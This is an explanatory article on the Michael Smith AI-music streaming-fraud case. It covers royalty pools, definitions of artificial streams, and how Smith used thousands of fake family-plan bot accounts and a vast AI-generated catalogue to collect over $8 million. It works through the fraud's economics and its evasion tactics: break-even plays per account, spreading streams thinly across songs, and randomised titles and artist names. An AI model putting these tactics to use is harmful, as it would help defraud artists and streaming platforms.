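# The Michael Smith Case of AI Music Streaming Fraud

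## The case in brief and how streaming royalties are paid

The Michael Smith case is a federal criminal case in Manhattan against a musician who collected streaming royalties on songs played by his own software. Smith, who was 54 at his sentencing, comes from Cornelius, North Carolina. He ran businesses, owned a small catalogue of his own music and once worked with the rapper and producer RZA on a television show, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*. From 2017 to 2024, he used bot accounts, which are software-operated accounts under false identities, to play songs he owned on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. Most of these songs were AI-generated, with little or no human composition or performance. The platforms counted the plays and paid him royalties, which prosecutors say totalled more than $8 million.

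Authorities arrested Smith on 4 September 2024, as Neumeister reported in *A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI* (2024). The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. Wire fraud is the US federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. He pleaded not guilty that month and was released on $500,000 bail, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty only to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October 2026 to 18 months in prison, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith must also serve two years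 of supervised release after prison and forfeit $8,091,843.64 to the government as the proceeds of his crime, according to NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs*. The indictment had alleged a larger sum, more than $10 million. Much of the public detail about the scheme comes from the indictment, and Smith's guilty plea to one of its three counts is not an admission of every allegation in it.

### From the subscription to the royalty pool

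Playing one's own songs can bring in more money than it costs because of how streaming platforms pay. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee for unlimited listening and does not buy individual songs. The platform counts streams, which are plays long enough to qualify for payment, and later uses the counts to decide how much each recipient gets.

Suppose that one subscriber's monthly fee comes to $15 after deductions, which Spotify says include taxes, card processing fees, billing costs and sales commissions. In its guide for artists, Spotify says that roughly two-thirds of its music revenue goes to rights holders, with about four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for compositions. On those proportions, the platform keeps $5, the owners of recordings get $8, and the owners of compositions get $2.

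The calculation so far does not depend on what this subscriber played. The platform combines her $8 and $2 with the corresponding amounts from all other subscribers, and treats advertising revenue from free listeners the same way. The result is a royalty pool, the share of a platform's revenue set aside for rights holders in one accounting period, normally a month. Money in the pool is no longer linked to the person who paid it.

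### Two routes to the rights holder

The pool has two parts because a piece of recorded music involves two separate pieces of property. One is the composition, meaning the melody, harmony and any words, and the other is the recording of a performance of it. A songwriter and a publisher may own the composition while a band and its label own the recording, and a single stream uses both.

Recording royalties take the shorter route, from the platform to the record label or distributor and then to the artist. A distributor delivers an artist's recordings to the platforms and passes the royalties back, so a musician without a label can reach Spotify or Apple Music. The artist's share depends on the contract. According to Spotify, a traditional label typically takes the larger part in return for marketing and other support, while artists on distribution deals can keep nearly everything after fees.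 Smith used distributors, and the indictment mentions three without naming them.

Songwriters and publishers earn two royalties on a composition: a performance royalty when it is publicly performed and a mechanical royalty when it is reproduced. US law treats a stream as both. Performing rights organisations such as ASCAP and BMI collect the performance royalties. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the US Copyright Office designated under the Music Modernization Act of 2018, collects the mechanical royalties. The MLC's *How It Works* explains that it matches the plays platforms report to the songs its members have registered, and pays the members monthly.

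The size of the mechanical pool comes from a formula in federal regulations. Three Copyright Royalty Judges set the rates for five years at a time, and the current period runs from 2023 to 2027. The MLC's *Explanation of Statutory Rates for Digital Audio Mechanical Uses* (2024) goes through the arithmetic:

1. The platform works out a total pool for songs. The starting amount is either a percentage of its revenue or a percentage of what it pays for recordings, depending on the rules for the type of service.
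2. It subtracts the performance royalties, at rates which the platforms negotiate with the performing rights organisations and mostly keep confidential.
3. If the remainder falls below a minimum amount per subscriber, where the rules prescribe one, the minimum replaces it. This gives the final mechanical pool.
4. The MLC divides that pool by the number of eligible plays in the month, and multiplies the result by the plays of each song.

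The song's money then goes to whoever has registered a share in it, so three co-owners might receive 45, 35 and 20 per cent. A play counts in this calculation only if it lasts at least 30 seconds, or the full length of a shorter recording. A play of a recording longer than five minutes counts as more than one play.

According to the Justice Department's indictment, Smith's contract with the AI music company that supplied the songs gave him full ownership of the intellectual property in them. He could therefore collect royalties by both routes, as the owner of the recordings through his distributors and as the songwriter through the MLC and the performing rights organisations. Many musicians can collect by only one route because they don't both write and perform their songs.

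Both routes also rely on the platforms' stream counts. The platforms send the rights organisations money along with streaming data, which the organisations use to divide it. On the recording side, the platform divides the money itself using its own counts. A false count that nobody catches therefore leads to false payments through both routes.

### Pro-rata division

The rule for dividing a pool is short:

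**payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams**

This is called pro-rata payment. An artist with 1 per cent of the streams gets 1 per cent of the pool. Spotify says every major streaming service pays by share of streams, and the indictment describes both the recording pool and the composition pool as divided this way. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the rule used by most subscription platforms. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) gives an artist's payment as d × m × β, where d is the artist's share of all streams, m is the number of subscribers, each paying a fee of 1, and β is the fraction of the fee that goes to artists. The pool is m × β.

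Suppose a very small platform has 1,000 subscribers, each of whom contributes $8 to the recording pool and plays 800 songs in a month. The pool is then $8,000, and there are 800,000 streams. An artist with 8,000 of those streams has 1 per cent of the total, so the artist's recordings earn $80.

That comes to one cent a stream, but the rate is not set in advance. If the same subscribers play twice as much music the next month, the pool is still $8,000 but there are 1.6 million streams, so each pays half a cent. An artist whose plays also doubled still gets $80, while one whose plays stayed at 8,000 gets $40.

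Spotify makes the same point about the "per-stream rate" that musicians like to compare between services. The rate is total payouts divided by total streams, so it rises when a service's customers listen less. Spotify has an interest in playing down a comparison that tends to make it look stingy, but the arithmetic is right. Apple Music has advertised an average of one cent per play, but it also calculates royalties by share of streams and acknowledges that the value of a play varies with subscription plan and country.

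Smith's own per-stream figures also varied. In an October 2017 email quoted in the indictment, he assumed an average of half a cent per stream. In February 2024 he wrote that his existing music had generated over 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, or about three-tenths of a cent per stream. The mix of platforms and plans and any withheld payments, among other things, could explain the difference. Multiplying his streams by a supposed standard rate is therefore a poor way to estimate what he earned.

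Royalties vary by plan and country because there is no single worldwide pool. Spotify's *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023) explains that the company calculates each rights holder's share separately for each country every month. A rights holder with one in every thousand streams in Mexico receives one-thousandth of the Mexican pool, whose size depends on what Mexican subscribers and advertisers have paid. The MLC likewise repeats its calculation each month for every type of service on every platform, with different formulas for free ad-supported listening, stand-alone subscriptions, and bundled subscriptions. Because each pool is divided separately, an extra stream takes money only from other streams in the same pool, and a royalty statement adds up the results from many pools.

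### What one very busy account does to the pool

Pro-rata payment also makes light listeners subsidise the artists that heavy listeners play, and Smith's scheme depended on this. In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 subscribers, where a stream is worth one cent, a subscriber who plays only 100 songs in the month pays $8 into the recording pool, but only $1 of it goes to the artists she played. The other $7 goes to artists whom other people played. A subscriber who plays 3,000 songs also pays in $8, but directs $30 to the artists he played. Some critics have long called this unfair and want each subscriber's fee to go only to the artists that subscriber played.

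Suppose one more account joins at the same $15 and plays 20,000 streams in the month, all from a single owner's catalogue.

| | Without the extra account | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording pool | $8,000 | $8,008 |
| All streams | 800,000 | 820,000 |
| Average value of a stream | 1.00 cent | 0.98 cent |
| Paid to the artist with 8,000 streams | $80.00 | $78.13 |
| Paid for the extra account's streams | none | $195.32 |

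The owner of the catalogue has spent $15 and received $195, before any distributor's fee. The account added only $8 to the pool, so the other $187 came from everyone else with music on the platform. Each of them lost a little over 2 per cent, which an artist earning $80 would hardly notice. The formula doesn't depend on whether a person was listening, so a real fan who played 20,000 songs in a month would have had the same effect.

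Yu calculates how many streams a fake account must generate to be worth buying. For somebody with no real listeners, the streams it can generate without detection must exceed the average subscriber's streams, multiplied by the cost of the account and divided by the part of the fee that reaches the pool. Here that is 800 × 15 ÷ 8, or 1,500 streams a month. Someone who also owns the compositions collects from the other $2 too, which lowers the threshold to 1,200. Both thresholds are above the average because the platform keeps part of every fee, so an account that streamed only as much as an ordinary subscriber would lose money for its owner. In the October 2017 email, Smith estimated about 636 plays per account per day, or roughly 19,000 a month.

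## What an artificial stream is and how Smith produced them

The pro-rata formula applies whether or not anyone is listening, so platforms, distributors and regulators have written rules that distinguish real listening from artificial streams. An artificial stream is a counted play that does not come from a real person choosing to listen. The exact wording varies by contract, and the differences matter when a real person is involved in some way.

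### Contracts and the federal rule

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment quotes three sets of terms that applied to Smith but does not name the companies. One platform's user guidelines forbade customers to increase play counts artificially, including by "any bot, script, or other automated process", but did not define "artificially". A distributor in Florida used trade slang, requiring customers to promise not to engage in "illegal boosting", "juicing" or anything similar that would inflate their streams. Prosecutors allege that Smith made this promise in March 2023, about six years into the scheme.

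A Manhattan distributor's terms came closer to a real definition. They covered plays created artificially, "by human or non-human means", that do not represent "bona fide end-user listening" by genuine consumers in the reporting country. Under this wording, people hired to tap on phones also produce artificial streams. The country matters because each has its own royalty pool, and a play credited to the wrong one takes money from the wrong artists. The terms also let the distributor decide in its "sole discretion" what counted as manipulation, which left customers little basis for disputing a doubtful case.

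The Manhattan wording closely resembles an industry code that the three major labels signed along with publishers and streaming services. MusicRow's *Major Music Industry Companies Sign “Code Of Best Practice” Against Streaming Manipulation* quotes the code's test, whether plays "represent genuine listening", and its exception for playback functions that the streaming service provides. Spotify's *Artificial Streaming* has a similar test of "genuine user listening intent". Automation is the most obvious sign of an artificial stream, but these definitions depend mainly on whether someone is really listening.

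Contracts govern recording royalties. Mechanical royalties are also subject to a federal regulation, 37 C.F.R. Part 385, which prosecutors cite in arguing that manipulated streams earn nothing. The current text, in eCFR's *Regulations of General Application* (2022), excludes anything caused by "User Manipulation" from its definition of a "Play". The term covers any behaviour that "artificially distorts the number of Plays", whether automated, as with bots, or manual, as with click farms, where people generate plays in bulk.

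Different wording covers the years 2018 to 2022. Under that version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 385* (2023), a play counted only if a human user had initiated or requested it. If one user played the same track more than 50 times in a row, every play after the fiftieth counted as non-human. This older wording covered click farms poorly because their workers do initiate each play, so the newer wording mentions click farms by name. Both versions exclude plays by bots, and Smith's scheme ran during both periods.

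An excluded play drops out of the MLC's total, which raises the value of all the others. The regulation also covers "Artificial Accounts", which are accounts that a platform has closed for manipulation and whose subscription fees it has refunded or never received. Under eCFR's *Royalty rates and calculations*, these accounts do not count as subscribers when the platform calculates the pool's minimum size. An undetected account whose fee has been paid still counts as a subscriber.

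### Four hard cases

Suppose a fan loops a ten-song, 40-minute album for eight hours overnight, which makes 120 plays. Under the 2018–2022 text, all 120 would have counted because no song plays twice in a row. If she had looped a single four-minute song instead, she would also have made 120 plays, but only the first 50 would have earned anything. That limit was arbitrary but definite, and the current text has no such number.

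Under the industry definitions, whether a fan's overnight streams are artificial depends on why she played the record on repeat. If she likes falling asleep to it, she has chosen to listen, even if she misses most of it, and has used a function the platform provides. Those streams seem genuine. If she muted the sound and left the house to help the band, the streams are artificial, though the platform's record of the night could look the same. Spotify's advice to artists, quoted in Sound Shock Audio's *Spotify urges artists to dissuade fans from inorganic streaming*, is to discourage fans from "inorganically" playing music on loop, so the advice depends on what "inorganically" means. For artists who play their own music, Soundrop's *What is Artificial Streaming* uses quantity as the test. The distributor accepts artists playing their own songs occasionally but objects to them looping their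 newest album for two days.

A band that asks its friends to play its record is doing ordinary promotion. If the friends listen, the streams are genuine, even if they did it out of loyalty. But the distributor iMusician lists asking friends to play a record over and over among the causes of artificial streaming.

In 2014, the American band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, and openly asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. The royalties were to pay for a tour with free admission. Louder reported that the album earned $19,655.56 from more than 5.5 million plays, or a little over a third of a cent each. Band member Stratton told Michigan Public (2014) that a fan who looped it all night would generate $4 at half a cent a stream. That implies 800 plays, or one every 36 seconds for eight hours, just above the 30 seconds a play needs to count. Smith later expected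 fewer plays than that from one of his bot accounts in a full day.

Streams can be artificial even when nobody is deceived about where they came from. Vulfpeck's fans were real people who pressed play on purpose, but there was nothing to hear, so the streams fail any test based on listening. As with bot streams, the money came out of what other musicians would have received. Unlike Smith, the band had told everybody what it was doing, so Spotify could decide how to respond. Spotify called the album a "clever stunt" and removed it after about seven weeks. According to Stratton, it said the album had violated its terms of use.

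In the third case, a promoter takes an artist's money and secretly uses bots. The streams are artificial whoever ordered them, but it is harder to decide how to treat the artist. Apple Music's *Protect yourself from stream manipulation* warns that companies selling extra plays often use bots and fake accounts. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* says that hiring such a service breaks Spotify's terms and that the company may withhold the royalties. An artist who believes the streams were real can send the distributor evidence of how the music was promoted. *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members* (2026), from the independent labels' association IMPALA, goes further by separating those who organise manipulation for profit from artists who buy promotion without understanding it, and from artists whose music somebody else has used without their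 knowledge.

*This Masquerade* (Soni, Sinner and colleagues, 2025), a discussion at a conference on copyright and technology, includes a real example of the last group. Patra Sinner, now general counsel of a distributor, previously managed an emerging artist. She and the artist declined a marketing company's services, but the company started them anyway over a weekend, and streams of a couple of the artist's tracks rose sharply. The company stopped after a few days and then asked for payment. Sinner worried that the platforms would notice and hold the streams against her client, and she didn't know whether reporting them would make matters worse.

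Smith suggested that promoters were responsible for the artificial streams. When a platform accused him of artificial streaming in 2019, he replied that he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate". One of his representatives gave the MLC a similar explanation in 2023. Prosecutors say he was running the bot accounts himself. They also allege that he had earlier tried to sell artificial streams to other musicians, which would have made him a promoter himself.

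Finally, a shop might run a playlist for ten hours a day. At three and a half minutes a song, that comes to about 170 plays a day, or 5,100 a month, far more than most private listeners play. The shopkeeper chose the music and the customers hear it, so these are not artificial streams in any ordinary sense. A business may not be a "genuine consumer", and it may need a different licence from the one that comes with a personal subscription, but those are separate problems. If the playlist is left on after closing time, nobody hears it, and a definition based only on listening would count those plays as artificial. The Manhattan distributor's terms are better here because they require artificial creation as well as the absence of a listener, so they would not cover a playlist left on by accident.

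### Accounts, software and royalties

Smith's streams had no listener at any point, so they raise none of these difficulties. Prosecutors say he created thousands of accounts on the platforms, used software to make them play songs he owned, and collected the royalties.

Creating the accounts took the most labour. Smith registered them under false names and paid people in the United States and abroad to enter the details. In May 2017 he told one of them to "Make up names and addresses", keep these consistent within each family, and make sure everyone was over 18.

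The families were there because Smith typically bought family plans, which cost less per person than individual subscriptions. The federal regulation describes such a plan as a discounted subscription for up to six members of a family or household. In the earlier small-platform example, an account that cost $15 a month had to play 1,500 songs to earn back its price from the recording pool. If that platform also sold a six-person plan for $24, each account would cost $4 and break even at 400 songs.

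Family plans also add less per account to the mechanical pool. Where the regulation sets a minimum amount per subscriber, it counts a family plan as 1.75 subscribers, however many people use it. Six accounts on one plan would therefore add less than a third as much to that minimum as six individual subscribers, but all their plays would count in full.

Smith paid with debit cards in false names, after telling the card issuer that the names belonged to his employees. According to the indictment, $1.3 million of his royalties went onto these cards between 2020 and 2023, so income from the third stage paid for more of the first.

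In the second stage, the software played his songs continuously on many accounts at once, without anyone selecting each song or pressing play. The third stage looked much like any musician's business, with distributors and rights organisations paying him.

The Record's *Man pleads guilty to $8 million AI-generated music scheme* reports that Smith admitted to using thousands of fake accounts to inflate the streams of hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The details about the debit cards and the May 2017 email come from the indictment, and no jury tested them because he pleaded guilty.

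### The email of October 2017

On 20 October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation of what the scheme could earn. The indictment reproduces its figures:

- 52 cloud computing accounts × 20 bot accounts each = 1,040 bot accounts
- 1,040 bot accounts × 636 plays a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day
- $3,307.20 × 30 days = $99,216 a month
- $3,307.20 × 365 days = $1,207,128 a year

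The 636 plays work out to one every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. Software could plausibly keep up that rate by playing short songs without a break, but a human listener, who has to sleep, could not.

The annual total is a projection. It assumes that every account runs every day, that no platform closes an account or withholds a payment, and that the average royalty is right. It also leaves out the cost of the subscriptions. It is therefore weak evidence of what Smith earned in 2017, but very good evidence of what he was trying to do. He calculated the total by multiplying accounts by plays by royalties, without considering an audience.

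By 5 June 2019, according to the indictment, Smith was telling two collaborators that they had reached 88 million total streams and were making about $110,000 a month. That income was slightly above his 2017 projection. He had started playing the AI-generated songs in about October 2018, so if the 88 million refers to those songs, they averaged about 380,000 streams a day, not much more than half the capacity he had calculated. But at half a cent per stream, making $110,000 a month would take 22 million streams, or over 700,000 a day. Either the daily volume had grown quickly over those eight months, or some of the money came from other music or from streams that paid more.

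The third figure comes from a February 2024 email in which Smith claimed more than 4 billion streams since 2019. The email implies a rate of three-tenths of a cent per stream. At that rate, the 661,440 daily plays of 2017 would have brought in about $724,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. The scheme earned as much as it did because the number of streams grew so much. If the total rose from 88 million in June 2019 to 4 billion in February 2024, Smith's songs averaged about 70 million streams a month in between.

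These are Smith's own numbers, and prosecutors describe the last of them as a boast. The 4 billion may also include streams he was never paid for. But he had little reason to mislead himself in 2017, and the platforms' data can at least support the size of the later figures.

### Taylor Swift and April 2023

The figure the press most widely reported compares Smith's streams with Taylor Swift's. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* quotes the prosecutors' comparison in full. In April 2023, Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million streams from family plans on YouTube Music, while Smith's bot accounts used family plans to stream his AI-generated songs 80.9 million times, 8.7 times as many.

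The comparison covers only family plans on YouTube Music. It leaves out everyone who played Swift's songs there with an individual subscription, or on Spotify, Apple Music or Amazon Music. Smith typically used family plans, so the category includes much of his YouTube Music activity but only a small part of Swift's audience. It would be hard to choose a category more favourable to him.

News coverage tended to leave out these limits as the story spread. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) kept them. The subtitle of the Tom's Hardware article left out the family plans, though the article itself included them. Leong (2026), in *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence*, left out both the family plans and the platform, and wrote that Swift's whole catalogue had "only managed 9.3 million streams" in the month. The prosecutors'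 statement does not support that. No one has shown that Smith had a bigger audience than Swift across streaming services, or even more plays than her on all of YouTube Music.

The comparison is limited, but it bears on how royalties were divided. If YouTube Music reported its family plans as a separate type of subscription, as the existence of these figures suggests, Smith's 80.9 million streams and Swift's 9.3 million counted toward shares of the same pool of mechanical royalties. The pro-rata formula would have assigned nearly nine times as much to his compositions as to the songs in her catalogue. He may not have received the money, because the MLC halted its payments to him in about March and April of that year.

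The 80.9 million streams in April 2023 work out to about 2.7 million a day. If each account still played 636 songs a day, Smith needed about 4,200 accounts on YouTube Music family plans alone. The month's total is also higher than the average of 70 million a month that his own email implies for all platforms, so either April 2023 was unusually busy or his claim of 4 billion streams was too low.

### How many bot accounts there were

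The indictment gives two seemingly inconsistent figures for the number of bot accounts. According to its opening paragraph, Smith used "over a thousand" simultaneously at the height of the scheme, but a later paragraph alleges that he had "as many as 10,000" active at certain points.

Both figures can be true, since 10,000 is over a thousand. They may also measure different things, because an account can be active, meaning open and able to play music, without playing at a given moment. The smaller figure probably comes from the October 2017 email, which gave a total of 1,040, though prosecutors don't explain where the figure comes from. That email dates from the first year of the scheme, before Smith had any AI-generated songs to play, so it is a poor guide to the peak. Thubron, in *Man who used 1,000 bots to stream AI songs pleads guilty*, combined the two passages and reported that the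 operation had 1,040 bots at its height. After the sentencing, NDTV reported that as many as 10,000 were in use at once.

As a check, the last column of this table shows how many accounts each of Smith's stream totals would require if every account played 636 songs a day.

| Period | Streams | Average per day | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017, projected | 661,440 a day | 661,440 | 1,040 |
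| October 2018 to June 2019 | 88 million | about 380,000 | about 600 |
| June 2019 to February 2024 | about 3.9 billion | about 2.3 million | about 3,600 |
| April 2023, YouTube Music family plans only | 80.9 million | about 2.7 million | about 4,200 |

The rate of 636 streams a day per account is Smith's estimate from 2017, and he could have changed the rate later. But to reach the April 2023 total with 1,040 accounts, he would have had to play a new song on every account every 33 seconds around the clock, leaving no accounts for the other platforms. It is much more likely that he was using several thousand accounts by then.

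Smith also cannot have typically run 10,000 accounts at 636 plays a day. They would have generated about 190 million streams a month, and more than 10 billion between June 2019 and February 2024, but he claimed 4 billion. He may have had 10,000 accounts only for short periods, or kept many of them idle for much of the day.

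## What the AI-generated songs contributed

Smith's bot accounts could only earn him money by playing songs he owned, and at first he owned very few. He needed more songs to keep the platforms from noticing the fake streams. A larger catalogue did not in itself increase his royalties, because under the pro-rata formula a million streams of one song earn as much as one stream each of a million songs.

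### Why the scheme needed volume

In emails quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, Smith told two collaborators on 4 October 2018 that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" to avoid trouble. On 26 December he wrote that they needed many songs quickly and mentioned the anti-fraud policies that "these guys are all using now". By 9 May 2019, the shortage of songs was limiting how much he could use the bots; he wrote that "if we get too many streams on one song it comes down".

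In March 2018, months before Smith had any AI-generated songs, a distributor warned him that one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse.

The table divides the 661,440 daily plays that Smith calculated in October 2017 among catalogues of three sizes and applies his estimate of half a cent per stream.

| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day | Plays per song in 30 days | Royalties per song in 30 days |
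|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 | 198,432 | $992.16 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 1,984 | $9.92 |
| 300,000 | 2.2 | 66 | $0.33 |

All three catalogues bring in the same $99,216 a month. But with 100 songs, each unknown track gets almost 200,000 plays a month, and each bot account has to play every song about six times a day. With 300,000 songs, each track gets about two plays a day, and an account playing 636 different songs a day would take more than 15 months to play them all once.

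These are averages, and Smith may have played some songs much more than others. The number of songs he needed also grew with the number of streams. If he had 300,000 songs in April 2023, the 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music family plans came to about 270 per song. He would have needed 1.2 million songs to get that down to 66. He had the same problem in June 2019, when he reported 88 million streams to his collaborators and asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more".

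Prosecutors somewhat exaggerate how thinly Smith could spread the plays. They write that if a billion streams were divided among tens of thousands of songs, each song would be streamed only "a couple of times", but with 50,000 songs it would be 20,000 times each. Smith's claimed total of 4 billion streams, divided among 300,000 songs, comes to about 13,000 per song over five years, or seven a day, which is still unremarkable for a single song.

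Spreading the plays across many songs only helps against a check that looks at one song at a time. The accounts were still playing music day and night, and the royalties from all the songs went to Smith. The size of the catalogue eventually attracted attention too. The MLC questioned how Smith could produce so much music so quickly, according to Music Business Worldwide, and he and his representatives denied that the music was AI-generated.

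### Where he looked for songs first

Smith's bots were running for more than a year before he had AI-generated songs. His own music was the easiest to use because he already owned it, but there was too little of it. When a platform accused him of artificial streaming in 2019, he defended the streams on "my two albums". If those albums had a dozen songs each and his bots had played only those songs at their full 2017 capacity, each song would have received more than 27,000 plays a day.

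Early in the scheme, Smith also used a music publicist's catalogue, but prosecutors say it did not contain enough songs for his needs. The indictment does not give the catalogue's size or explain how he and the publicist shared the money.

Smith then tried selling artificial streams to other musicians, who would pay him for plays or give him a share of the royalties his bots earned for them. His customers would supply the songs, so he would not have to own any. But musicians usually have small catalogues. If each customer brought a 12-song album, Smith would have needed more than 800 customers to reach 10,000 songs, and 25,000 to reach 300,000.

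Prosecutors say this plan, too, failed for lack of volume. It had other drawbacks. Smith would have had to share the royalties with his customers or settle for a fee, and any customer who understood what he was selling could have reported him.

In about 2018, Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter. They ran a trial in October, which the promoter called a "proof of concept". By 18 October, Smith had reported hundreds of thousands of streams of the AI-generated songs, about as many as his accounts could produce in a day at their 2017 rate. The promoter replied that they had "proved the model works".

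### The supply agreement

Around 1 February 2019, Smith and the chief executive signed a "Master Services Agreement". The company would provide between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, which Smith would own outright. He would pay the company $2,000 a month or 15 per cent of the streaming revenue from the songs, whichever was greater.

At the minimum payment, a song cost Smith between 20 cents and $2, depending on how many the company delivered. Once the songs earned more than about $13,300 a month, the 15 per cent share applied instead. On the $110,000 a month that Smith reported in June 2019, that share would have been $16,500. But in the same message he said the chief executive and the promoter were each receiving 10 per cent, or $11,000. The indictment does not explain the difference. The parties may have changed their terms, or Smith may have been describing a separate arrangement for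 the two men's personal shares.

Under either arrangement, the supplier earned more when the songs got more plays. Record labels work on the same basis, so this is not suspicious in itself. Prosecutors rely on the emails to show that the supplier and the promoter knew where the plays came from.

Smith must have received far more than the contract's minimum of 1,000 songs a month, which would have given him only 60,000 after five years. A catalogue of 300,000 would have required an average of 5,000 a month. Prosecutors say he received thousands each week, which would put some months close to the contract's maximum or above it.

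The agreement made Smith responsible for the metadata, including song titles and artist names. The audio files typically arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, which he replaced with randomly generated titles and artists. The indictment lists 25 alphabetically consecutive song titles, from "Zygophyceae" to "Zyzomys". Most look like obscure dictionary words, though a few are combinations such as "Zygotic Washstands". The artists had names like "Calm Baseball", "Callous Humane" and "Camel Edible".

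Prosecutors say the artist names were meant to make the songs look like real artists' work. Some of the names are strange, but bands often have strange names. Using many invented artists also made the scheme less conspicuous, because 300,000 songs under a single name would have stood out even if each had few streams. The indictment's list of artists contains 25 names between "Calliope Bloom" and "Camel Edible", a very small part of the alphabet, so there were probably thousands in all.

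The chief executive did not seem to think highly of the product at first. In March 2019 he reminded Smith that it was not "music" but "instant music", and added a winking face. In August 2020 he told Smith, who was his customer, that song quality was "10x-20x better", but did not say how he had measured the improvement. He also said the company could now generate vocals, which suggests that the earlier songs were instrumental.

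Prosecutors say the songs' improved quality made the platforms less likely to detect the scheme. The bots would have played songs of any quality, and royalties do not depend on quality, so the improvement would have helped only when a person or software examined the recordings. No public evidence shows how many earlier songs were detected because of their lower quality.

### The alleged co-conspirators

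The indictment does not name the chief executive, the promoter, the publicist or the person whom Smith asked in 2017 to make up names for family plans. It calls them CC-1 to CC-4, short for "co-conspirator", which is the prosecutors' allegation. A criminal conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so Smith's guilty plea implies that he had at least one partner, but it does not prove the case against any particular person.

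When Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, Music Business Worldwide reported that the legal status of the chief executive and the promoter was not public. Prosecutors chose the email excerpts that appear to incriminate the two, who have not had a trial at which they could respond.

### What AI did in the scheme

The evidence that AI made the songs is strong. It includes the supply agreement, the chief executive's emails, and Smith's admission that he inflated the streams of AI-generated songs. But Smith bought the songs from a company rather than making them himself. The Record describes this correctly, but Pye (2026), in *Apple Music Has Flagged 2B Fraudulent Streams. Here's What I Actually See*, writes that Smith used AI tools to produce the tracks, and Jay Clayton, then the US Attorney in Manhattan, said that Smith had "generated" them.

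Nothing in the indictment suggests that AI operated the bot accounts. Smith bought "macros", small pieces of code that repeat a set of actions, and modified them to play music continuously. He ran them on rented virtual computers, with several accounts open in different browser tabs. This kind of automation existed long before generative AI, and it did not require any judgements about music. The A.V. Club's *North Carolina man becomes first-ever guy to plead guilty* nevertheless reported that Smith used AI on "both sides" of the scheme.

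Thubron similarly calls the artist names AI-generated. The indictment says only that Smith generated them at random, which a short program with a word list could have done.

The government's wording has added to the confusion. In announcing the sentence, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that Smith had exploited "super intelligence technology". In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, and Smith had no such system. NDTV explains that President Trump had signed an executive order the previous week telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

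Prosecutors do not allege that the songs imitated particular musicians, although some reports suggested this. Boing Boing's *Massive AI streaming fraud farm busted by the FBI* (2024) called the songs "ripoffs of actual artists' music". Prosecutors say Smith wanted the songs to appear to come from real artists, meaning human beings in general, and he generated all the artist names they list. Imitating a famous singer would probably have harmed the scheme by attracting fans, and then complaints from the singer's label.

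The fraud charge does not depend on AI having made the songs. They were actual recordings, and a platform could have paid royalties on them if people had chosen to listen. Prosecutors have repeatedly called the songs "fake", which may have encouraged misunderstanding on this point.

### Whether the fraud needed AI

Artificial streaming does not require AI-generated music. Smith was doing it without any in 2017, and a Danish court convicted a man of using bots to inflate the streams of just 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide. He was also convicted of copyright infringement, which suggests at least some of the music came from other people. Pye, an artist manager who studied streaming fraud at university, considers Smith's methods "not particularly novel".

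It is harder to say whether Smith could have made $8 million without AI. If he had spread his 2017 streaming capacity over only 689 tracks, each would have had 960 plays a day. His later volume was several times greater, so each track would then have had thousands of plays a day. Prosecutors say he needed far more songs than he owned to make any meaningful amount of money.

Smith could have paid people to write the songs instead. Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) points out that music was already plentiful before generative AI, because home recording, sample libraries and cheap distribution had made it much easier to produce and release. If Smith had hired 40 composers at $100 per simple instrumental, and each had finished one every working day, they could have written 10,000 in about a year. His claimed 4 billion streams would then have averaged about 220 plays per song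 per day over five years, which is high for unknown music but not absurd. With $12 million in total royalties, the average song would have earned $1,200.

A human catalogue could have been profitable, at least in theory. But Smith would have had to spend $1 million before he knew how long the songs would stay online. He would also have had to deal with dozens of composers, who might have wondered what he was doing with their work. The AI company, by contrast, charged a minimum of $2,000 a month and took more only when the songs earned more.

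Paying people to write 300,000 songs would have been impractical. The same $12 million comes to only $40 per song, before subtracting the cost of the accounts and the shares of Smith's partners. Few composers would write a song and give up all rights to it for less than that. AI made a very large catalogue affordable and let Smith build it with only a few people involved, although the fraud did not require AI.

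Despite the large catalogue, the MLC stopped paying Smith in the spring of 2023, about four and a half years after the first streams of his AI-generated songs. Nobody can say how much sooner he would have been caught with only 10,000 songs.

### What newer song generators have changed

Smith depended on a company with its own technology and a chief executive willing to supply him with songs in bulk. Today anyone can use a commercial generator such as Suno, which produces a finished song from a written description. Thubron cites figures from the Guardian and Billboard that Suno has 2 million subscribers and generates 7 million songs a day. At that rate, the service as a whole produces 10,000 songs, the monthly maximum in Smith's contract, in about two minutes, and a catalogue of 300,000 in about an hour.

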